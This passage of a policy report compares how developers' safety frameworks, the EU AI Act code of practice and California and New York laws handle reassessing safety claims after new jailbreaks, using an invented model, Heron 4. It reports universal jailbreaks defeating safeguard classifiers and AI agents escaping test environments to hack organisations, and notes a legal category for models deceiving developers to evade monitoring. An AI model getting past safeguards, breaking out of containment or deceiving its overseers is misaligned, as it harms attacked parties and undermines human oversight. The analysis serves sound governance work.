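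If a clause like condition (b) had covered Anthropic's January 2026 claim, UK AISI's attack would have triggered the clause even if it had broken only the older classifiers. Counting from the public announcement on 17 February, Anthropic would have had to decide by 24 February whether to reassess the claim, and finish any reassessment by 19 March. The actual deadlines would have been earlier, because UK AISI told Anthropic about the attack before the announcement.

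Thirty days may be too short for an attack that takes weeks to reproduce. A developer might then have to let a true claim lapse and restore it later, which would be unfair to the developer but would not mislead its customers. The clause also needs a backstop date, because the attack that matters may go unreported.

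## What developers' safety frameworks promise, and how they have changed

In their safety frameworks, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all promise regular reviews and the reassessment of any model that becomes much more capable. None of the frameworks contains anything like the Heron 4 clause or lists a new attack as a reason to reopen a published claim. The companies also revise their frameworks, so a claim can go out of date because the standard behind it has changed.

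### What reopens a judgement

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Under it, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which accompanies one release, a Risk Report covers every model Anthropic offers to the public on a chosen coverage date, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic must discuss in each report how well its safeguards work and whether the models' benefits justify their risks. The coverage date can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic added that allowance in July so that staff would not have to work last-minute changes into a report meant to stay useful for months.

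An attack can therefore go unmentioned for months. Suppose one report has a coverage date of 1 January and comes out on 31 January, and the next comes out on 31 July. Anthropic would not have to discuss an attack published on 2 January until the July report, almost seven months later. It may include newer information in the January report, but does not promise that this information will be complete.

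Anthropic must publish an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models do, in which case it has 30 days to publish. A universal jailbreak of an existing model does not by itself require an analysis between reports.

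Anthropic also promises to keep its safeguards in line with its latest report or to disclose the differences, generally in the next report. This promise covers changes the company itself makes. If somebody finds a way past a classifier that Anthropic hasn't changed, the report still describes the classifier accurately, but its assessment of how well the classifier works may now be wrong.

Google reviews its *Frontier Safety Framework* at least once a year. In version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, it promises an earlier review if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, "has been materially undermined". That condition is hard for a single attack to meet, because an attack could defeat one model's safeguards and leave the framework as a whole intact.

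Google's promise about individual models is weaker. It writes a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level", the point at which the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. After release, these safety cases "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring", but Google does not commit to updating them and sets no deadline. Google says its process will help it detect changes that "invalidate our risk assessment", so it evidently expects some of its judgements to fail. It does not promise to tell people who relied on the old assessment.

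OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the strongest wording on safeguards. If the company finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would surely count as such evidence, and OpenAI updated the safeguards afterwards. But the promise has no deadline, and OpenAI can complete the review without publishing the result or correcting a system card. An attack on a rival's classifiers might not count as evidence, even if it disproved an assumption both companies had made.

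OpenAI could make the phrase "as expected" testable by publishing its thresholds for safeguards. Its framework already requires it to choose a way to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and a threshold for the result. Its examples of measures include the resources red-teamers need to succeed, the number of jailbreaks found by monitoring and the time OpenAI takes to patch a new one. If the thresholds were public, an outsider with a working jailbreak could tell whether the safeguard had fallen below the required level.

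On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. The company says it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". These conditions are close to a list of triggers for reassessment, but OpenAI does not promise to publish them, so customers can't check whether one has occurred.

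For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI also promises to update its report on a model if the basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are a gain in capability from further training, a riskier use of the model and a serious incident. A new attack could qualify, but it isn't among the examples.

Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update. A jailbreak does not change a model's capabilities, so this review could leave a false claim about safeguards uncorrected. Catching the problem would then depend on the rule about undermined justifications.

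The table compares the four documents.

| Framework | Fixed interval | Capability trigger | Safeguard trigger | Named attack trigger | Public changelog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model, or discovery of a significantly riskier internal one | None between reports | None | Yes, back to version 1.0 |
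| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Yearly review of the framework | New version with a material gain that could undermine the case for accepting its risks | Safety cases "may be updated" after monitoring | None | List of versions, with changes summarised for 3.1 only |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Yearly review of the framework | Deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold not covered by an existing safeguards report | Review on "reasonable evidence" of failure | None | Yes, for version 2 |
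| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Six-monthly decision on updating model reports; yearly review of the framework | Material change in capability | Update if the basis for accepting risk is "materially undermined" (EU models) | None | Promised within 30 days of a material update |

Other developers' policies appear to follow a similar pattern. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares policies from a wider group of companies. In August 2025, the elements it listed included timelines for testing models during training and before and after release. It also listed plans to update the policy periodically, and commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerged before the company had safeguards for them. These elements depend on the calendar or on the model's development, not on what attackers discover.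 METR stressed that each policy is different, so some companies may promise more.

### Why capabilities get more attention than attacks

Companies have built early warnings for new capabilities but not for new attacks. Google sets "alert thresholds" to flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. OpenAI watches for better elicitation methods and reassesses its tests when needed. It also reconsiders a model if the conditions of use change so much that the old reports no longer apply, for example when OpenAI lets customers fine-tune the model.

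Reassessment is tied to capability partly for historical reasons. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that, until then, its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to release. Early frameworks were mainly meant for determining when a model would become dangerous, so a more capable model was the obvious trigger. Companies now release models they believe would be dangerous without safeguards, so claims about the safeguards' robustness matter much more. A capability trigger is also more convenient for a company, which decides when to train and release a model but can't control when somebody publishes an attack.

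Capability triggers can take effect quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, then an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and outside organisations to test the model.

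OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the threshold. A developer applying the same approach to a robustness claim would mark it as doubtful once it could no longer rule out that a new attack worked. OpenAI's promise to review safeguards that are "not working as expected" is harder to trigger, because it requires evidence that they have failed.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

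Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy. The table lists how long each one lasted and the change that matters most for dated claims.

| Version | Took effect | Days until replaced | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | 392 | First version, with a three-month evaluation interval |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 167 | Six-month interval; a broader argument replaced tests chosen in advance |
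| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 44 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 286 | Narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 37 | Complete rewrite; Risk Reports introduced |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 27 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Company's oversight trust may request outside review of a Risk Report |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 43 | Revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
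| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | – | Coverage date; threshold for automated research revised again |

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six and clarified how to measure it. The change came after Anthropic missed a deadline. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) says that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days late and that the delay had allowed better tests.

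Three days is about 3% of three months, so a one-week grace period would have solved that problem. Anthropic's other reason was that the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. This is plausible, because the same internal review found that some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. More time should help staff avoid such gaps, but it lets an outdated claim that a model lacks a capability stand for longer. Anthropic could have kept a quick check every three months and added a thorough one every six.

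The promises about safeguards changed more in 2026. Version 2.2 kept the deployment rules of version 2.0, under which Anthropic would not deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Any system open to the general public had to pass intensive red-teaming, which tested claims of robustness, although Anthropic judged the result. In October 2024 the company outlined non-binding plans to respond rapidly to jailbreaks by patching them, retraining its classifiers and testing them against the new methods. The plans did not include correcting published claims.

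Anthropic had also promised to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its policy. It argued that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

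For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic now promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which developers should make a strong case that their safeguards are difficult to get past reliably and for long. Anthropic expects to meet this standard too, but says it can't guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers".

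The promise stops Anthropic from weakening its classifiers below a certain point to reduce false alarms. But the standard for comparison is its initial classifiers, which become less robust as attacks improve. Suppose experts needed 40 hours to break the initial classifiers and 80 hours to break the current ones, and a new tool cuts those times to one hour and two hours. The current classifiers would still easily meet the standard, although neither set would delay an expert for long. UK AISI's February attack may well have broken the generation of classifiers that Anthropic still used as its standard in July. Requiring classifiers to withstand expert attack for a minimum number of hours, tested against attacks up to a stated date, would avoid this problem.

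### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet defined what safeguards a model at the Critical level would need, but it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached that level. Until it defined those safeguards, the framework required it to halt further development of any model with Critical hacking ability.

Astra reached that level before OpenAI published the expected update. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it "will evolve" the framework and needed a broader approach, citing Astra and the Hugging Face incident. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewrite was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, linking to the April 2025 framework as the basis for that judgement. It published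 Astra's system card two days later.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. Many Astra workloads also stayed paused until they could meet the new security requirements, but some training and evaluation of Astra continued in environments that already met them. The April 2025 framework contains no Critical standard. If the new requirements were that missing standard, OpenAI complied, but if they were only emergency measures, it should have stopped all further development of Astra.

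eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) asked whether the next framework would turn these emergency safeguards into permanent requirements. No new version appears to have followed by early December. On 18 November the company published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a description of how it contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and protects against misuse after release. An explanation of current practice is useful, but it does not replace the framework behind the judgements in Astra's system card.

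One of the August measures shows how a stricter rule for safety claims could work. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI has no such default for its published safety claims, which stay in place while the company investigates a reported jailbreak.

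### When the standard behind a claim changes

A safety claim usually combines a test result with a judgement, such as that a model is "below the High threshold" or that its safeguards are "sufficient". The judgement depends on how the framework defines those terms. When a developer replaces its framework, a claim can become unclear or wrong even if the model has not changed and nobody has attacked it.

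Developers sometimes drop the terms they used in older risk ratings. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels and stopped tracking persuasion as a category. A "medium" rating for persuasion in an older system card therefore can't be compared with anything in the current framework. OpenAI's newer governance framework covers "harmful manipulation", but the company calls its approach to that risk exploratory and uses different tiers from the old ratings.

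A revision can also settle a case that the old wording left open. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold total gain (3 × 3). Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Suppose that AI tools would have doubled the rate, but a shortage of chips slowed progress by the same amount, so the gain that year was still ninefold. Readers of earlier versions could have disagreed about whether the model had crossed the threshold. Under version 3.4 it has not, so a claim that the model was below the threshold could have been open to dispute in June but correct by July.

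The date of a safety claim does not always identify the standard it uses, because a company can have two frameworks at once. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition in its Frontier Governance Framework includes the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A statement that a model's safeguards "sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm" would be a much stronger claim under the second definition.

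How a new attack affects a safety claim depends on which version of the developer's framework applies. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework was in force in January 2026, when the company reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. UK AISI announced its attack on 17 February, and version 3.0 replaced version 2.2 a week later. Under version 2.2, the attack would raise the question of whether the system could still pass intensive red-teaming. Under version 3.4, the question is whether the classifiers are still at least as robust as the first ones, and a system could meet that standard even if it failed the red-teaming.

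A safety claim should therefore name the framework, version and threshold that the developer used. This adds only one row to the dated record, such as "Judged under: Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, effective 14 May 2025". When a new version appears, the developer can check whether the changes affect the claim. If they do, it may be able to judge the old test results against the new wording, or it may need new tests.

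A framework change would often require little reassessment. Anthropic made five main changes in version 3.4 of its framework, and only the new definition of the research threshold could alter the verdict on a model. The others concerned how it writes, shares, redacts and reviews Risk Reports. For example, Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 relied on a misalignment assessment from June, and version 3.4 took effect in between. Version 3.4 did not change the misalignment threshold, so it did not undermine the assessment. But readers can work this out only if they know which version applied to each document.

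Public changelogs make such checks much easier. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its minor revisions but lists none for version 3.0, which changed the most. In the changelog, Anthropic only describes that version as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate explanation. Readers who want to know whether a claim made under version 2.2 still holds have to compare the two texts themselves.

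### Learning or loosening

Anthropic and OpenAI both call their frameworks living documents, and some of their revisions reflect experience. Anthropic rewrote its definition of faster AI research in version 3.1 after readers pointed out that the old wording was ambiguous. Google's version 3.1 added thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe, and raised the recommended security for several kinds of dangerous model. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged OpenAI's 2025 version "clearly better" than the previous one, partly because it gave more attention to the dangers of misaligned models inside the company. If companies had kept their 2023 rules unchanged, they would have been committed to tests that their own experts no longer considered the best available.

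Other changes made the companies' obligations easier to meet. Anthropic doubled an interval after missing it and stopped promising to reach an acceptable level of risk regardless of what its rivals did. OpenAI gave less priority to safety drills and moved persuasion out of its framework, saying that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, objected that society could not simply cope with the most extreme persuasion described in the first version, and that companies should track such dangers long before they arrive. AI Lab Watch also complained that OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, and that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

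A developer can also loosen its safety standard without revising its framework. Google considers whether other public models already offer the same dangerous capability with weaker safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the rival. A claim that a model's risk is acceptable may therefore depend on what competitors had released when it was made, which is another reason to date the claim.

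Neither the number of revisions nor the direction of a single change shows which reading is right. In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its security standard had to stop. The company argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them one. That is a reasonable argument for spending less effort on insiders, but it also makes the robustness of the classifiers more important. This strengthens the case for requiring reassessment when new attacks appear, and Anthropic did not add such a requirement.

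A better test is whether a revision changes the verdict on a model that the company has released or is about to release. Relaxing a rule shortly before it would have blocked a release is more suspicious than relaxing one that no model is close to breaking, which may well reflect learning. Developers could make this easy to check by judging their current claims under both the old and the new version each time they revise a framework. If a verdict became more favourable without any new evidence, readers would know that the revision was the reason.

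Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals for improving its safeguards. It says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because the company can't achieve it, but it makes no such promise about its safety policy.

Each company also approves its own revisions. Anthropic's board does so in consultation with the oversight trust, and OpenAI's leadership decides after a recommendation from an internal safety group. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. A looser policy is easier to follow, so a company could do well in such reviews while lowering its standards.

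## What EU and US rules require

Unlike safety frameworks, which companies can revise themselves, the EU's rules for the most advanced AI models are legally binding. A detailed code explains how to follow them, and one part of it works much like an expiry condition. California's law on the same subject took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both state laws deal mainly with publishing safety plans and reporting serious harm, so a new jailbreak may not trigger either of them.

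### A voluntary code and a binding law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

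These duties are binding, but the Act gives little detail on how to carry them out. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies that detail. According to CSET, regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the Act, while other companies have to prove compliance another way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

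### When a justification stops holding

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code contains the rules on reassessment. Before releasing a model, a developer must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and give "the reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's governance framework uses almost the same words.

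Those conditions amount to a list of triggers written in advance. Measure 7.2 sets no minimum level of precision for them. A developer could write a trigger that an outsider could check, such as "somebody publishes an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks for less than $1,000", or a vague one, such as "our safeguards become ineffective", which would leave the AI Office and the developer to argue about whether that had happened.

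Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The measure gives five examples:

1. One of the conditions listed under Measure 7.2 has occurred.
2. The model's capabilities, its behavioural tendencies or what it has the means to do have changed materially or will do so, for example because of further training, new tools or more computing power.
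3. The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially or will do so.
4. Serious incidents or near misses have occurred that involve the model or a similar one.
5. Developments have materially undermined the external validity of the developer's tests, materially improved the best available testing methods, or otherwise suggested that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

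The fifth example covers many jailbreaks, although none of the examples mentions them. "External validity" means test results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. UK AISI's February attack undermined the external validity of human red-teaming, so a developer whose report relied on human testers would have had reason to update it, even if nobody had tried the new method on its model.

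The fourth example also extends to other companies' models, but it is less clear when a jailbreak counts as a near miss. The code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. If criminals jailbreak a model to attack a power grid and fail, that surely qualifies, but a researcher's demonstration of a jailbreak may not.

An update requires the developer to identify and analyse the risks again and decide whether they are still acceptable, although it can reuse earlier work that remains valid. If the risks are no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to improve the safeguards, assess the model again, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary".

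### How long the developer has

Under the code, a developer should complete an update "within a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the reason for one, whether or not the attack is public, but the code doesn't define "reasonable". It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, so a thorough reassessment could easily take more than a month.

The company faces no fixed deadline until it has approved the update internally. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access. The company may take up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. That report must include the justification and the conditions under which it would no longer hold.

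The rule is stricter when the reason for the update is a deliberate change to the model. The developer must then finish both the assessment and the report before releasing the change. In an emergency, a developer can probably repair its safeguards against a jailbreak first and report afterwards, because the jailbreak, not the repair, is the reason for the update. Otherwise it would have to leave the jailbreak working while it finished the paperwork.

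Measure 7.6 also contains a backstop. A developer must send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process.

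The first exception weakens the backstop for new attacks, because a developer can argue that a jailbreak does not change the model. The AI Office could cite an appendix that lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" under "model affordances and other systemic risk sources". ("Affordances" is the code's word for what a model has the means to do.) But the appendix does not specify whether this vulnerability is an affordance or one of the other risk sources.

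The third exception lets a developer do less work on a new model by comparing it with an older "safe reference model". The older model loses that status if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are not acceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. This fixed deadline makes the rule firmer than those for the first two exceptions, but six months is a long time to rely on a comparison that has failed.

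### Is a six-monthly report worth the work?

Industry opposed fixed reporting intervals while the code was still a draft. A paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, criticised a proposal for companies to report every six months on whether their frameworks were adequate and whether they had followed them. It argued that such reports "are not risk-based" and would divert safety researchers to writing redundant documents. It proposed that companies update their reports only when they judged that "major shifts in a model's risk profile" made this necessary.

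The concern about wasted effort is reasonable, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for lengthening its evaluation interval. But the final code addresses much of this concern. Companies now assess their frameworks once a year unless something goes wrong sooner, and the six-monthly rule covers only their most capable models. Developers can reuse assessments that are still valid and combine several models in one report. Under the code, the level of detail should also be proportionate to the risk.

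Relying on major shifts alone would remove the backstop and leave the company to notice each shift and decide whether it was major. Even the final code arguably weakens the backstop too much. The first exception would be better if it let a developer skip the report only when neither the model nor the known attacks on it had changed materially. Checking for new attacks would take much less work than a full report.

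### Changelogs, monitoring and outside evaluators

Measure 1.3 requires a changelog for every update to a company's safety framework, giving the version number, the date, and what changed and why. Measure 7.6 requires the same for Model Reports. A company must also assess its framework every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its own adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". One example is that safeguards "have become or are likely to become materially less effective". The words "likely to become" are useful because a company may have to act on a promising new attack method before anyone has used it successfully. But the assessment covers the company's procedures, so it need not correct a particular claim in a system card.

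When developers test a safeguard, the code also requires them to take into account the probability that its effectiveness will change in future. They could do this by estimating how long a robustness claim is likely to hold, although the lack of data on past claims would make the estimate rough.

Measure 3.5 requires developers to monitor their models after release, partly to learn whether a Model Report needs updating. Suggested methods include bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels and watching public forums. The monitoring requirement makes it harder for a company to avoid its duties by not looking for attacks.

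Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may skip this only if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

A developer may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data. It can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", for example because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would probably qualify. Measure 3.5 doesn't specify who decides whether the exception applies, so the developer will probably make the first decision. But a longer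 delay doesn't suspend the duty to update the Model Report, because the developer already knows about the attack.

Customers may see little of this, because the AI Office receives the full Model Report but a company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticised this limit because it reduces public scrutiny. A company could tell the AI Office that a safeguard had failed while its system card still described the safeguard as robust. There is a good argument that publication would then be necessary, since customers who know about the failure can turn off risky features.

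### What the Commission has enforced

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing to answer an information request is punishable on its own. The AI Office could therefore ask a company which attacks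 have appeared since its last tests and why they do not undermine its Model Report.

The AI Office prefers to begin with private "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. Its first reported use of those powers, by September, was to request information from selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not name the developers.

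The most prominent case concerns AI agents that got out of test environments last summer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. The Commission sent them information requests in October. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

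Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the AI Act covers models that escape from tests, since the Act exempts research. One possible answer, according to Stanciuc's report, is that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The answer matters for Measure 7.6 because serious incidents are one of its grounds for an update. If the exemption applies, the Commission may find it harder to insist that a company reconsider its released models after an unreleased one goes wrong.

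This case doesn't show what happens when an outsider's attack disproves a robustness claim. No Model Report update prompted by a new jailbreak appears to be public, although the AI Office could have received one in confidence.

Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can also report suspected violations by its provider, through a channel announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Such a business may be the first to notice that a safeguard no longer works. The AI Office may need this help. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned that nobody at the office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI, and they recommended a dedicated foresight unit. The office has since gained a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser.

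### California and New York

California's *SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, which can be part of a system card.

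SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer will revisit it, "including any criteria that trigger updates". The word "any" suggests that a developer need not have such criteria. The law does not require developers to update a system card when someone discovers a new attack.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

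- Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

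The list of incidents does not include jailbreaks. The office's first yearly report on the listed incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect the same day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, amendments that brought it close to California's law. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the two laws' thresholds, yearly review, 30-day rule for publishing changes and four kinds of incident are essentially the same. The main difference is New York's shorter reporting deadline. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe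 so. Penalties for failing to report start at $1 million and rise to as much as $3 million for later violations.

New York's financial regulator will enforce the Act and has broad power to write rules implementing it, which California's agency lacks. The regulator might use this power to clarify when a developer has to revisit its framework, but it is less clear whether it could add jailbreaks to the list of incidents.

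Both laws may change soon. In September, California's governor asked state agencies for recommendations, which were due on 16 November, on expanded incident reporting and mandatory independent verification (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state laws for three years.

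### One jailbreak under each rule

Suppose the developer of Heron 4, an invented model, has signed the EU code and exceeds both US thresholds. It releases the model in the EU, California and New York on 1 February 2027. On 1 June, researchers publish a universal jailbreak for hacking tasks that works through the ordinary API. The developer learns of it that day and reproduces it by 8 June. No criminal appears to have used it yet.

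Under the EU code, the developer must act if its Model Report relied on the safeguards to make the risk acceptable, but not if it argued that Heron 4 was too weak at hacking to be dangerous even without them. Suppose the report did rely on the safeguards, the new tests take 20 business days, and managers approve the updated report on 16 July. The AI Office must then have access to it by 23 July, 52 days after the jailbreak became public. That might well be a reasonable time for updating the report, but it would be too long to leave the jailbreak working if the risk had become unacceptable. In that case, the developer would have to restrict the model or repair the safeguards much sooner.

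The six-monthly update would be due by 1 August, but the developer might argue that it is exempt because the model has not changed. If the developer had not signed the code, the AI Act would still require it to assess and reduce the risk, but the code's list of reasons for an update would not apply.

The jailbreak alone does not require a report in California or New York. A repair to the safeguards would require a new transparency report only if it made Heron 4 a "substantially modified version". Each developer describes in its framework how it decides whether a model meets that definition.

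Both states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. California exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If the February system card claimed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, that claim was accurate when the developer published it. SB 53 doesn't settle whether leaving the claim online counts as making it again. The developer would find it much harder to defend repeating the claim in July, after reproducing the jailbreak. A claim that began "As of 1 February 2027" would still be true, so a developer has a legal reason to date its claims.

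Suppose a criminal uses the jailbreak to cause $2 billion in damage, and the developer learns of Heron 4's involvement on 14 June. The EU code gives the developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. In the two states, the developer's duty could depend on how closely the criminal supervised the model. The states' definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight". If the criminal directed each step, the attack might not qualify despite the damage. The definition is broader for biological and chemical weapons, where it covers expert-level help to a person.

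| Rule | Jailbreak alone, published 1 June | Unsupervised attack causing $2 billion in damage, known to the developer on 14 June |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Reassess and update the Model Report within a reasonable time, if the justification relied on the safeguards | First report by 19 June, or 16 June for critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, without the code | Continue to assess and reduce the risk | Report the incident; the code's deadlines are not binding |
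| California's SB 53 | No specific duty, unless the developer's framework creates one | Report by 29 June |
| New York's RAISE Act | No specific duty, unless the developer's framework creates one | Report by 17 June |

The state laws could do more than the table suggests, because they require large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If Heron 4's developer put its trigger clause in its framework, California's attorney general could enforce the promise to reassess within 30 days. But a company can avoid that duty by not making the promise, so the laws give cautious companies a reason to keep their promises vague. Lawmakers could remove that incentive by requiring every framework to name at least one kind of new attack that triggers reassessment of a safety claim and set a deadline for it.

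## What should happen when a claim lapses

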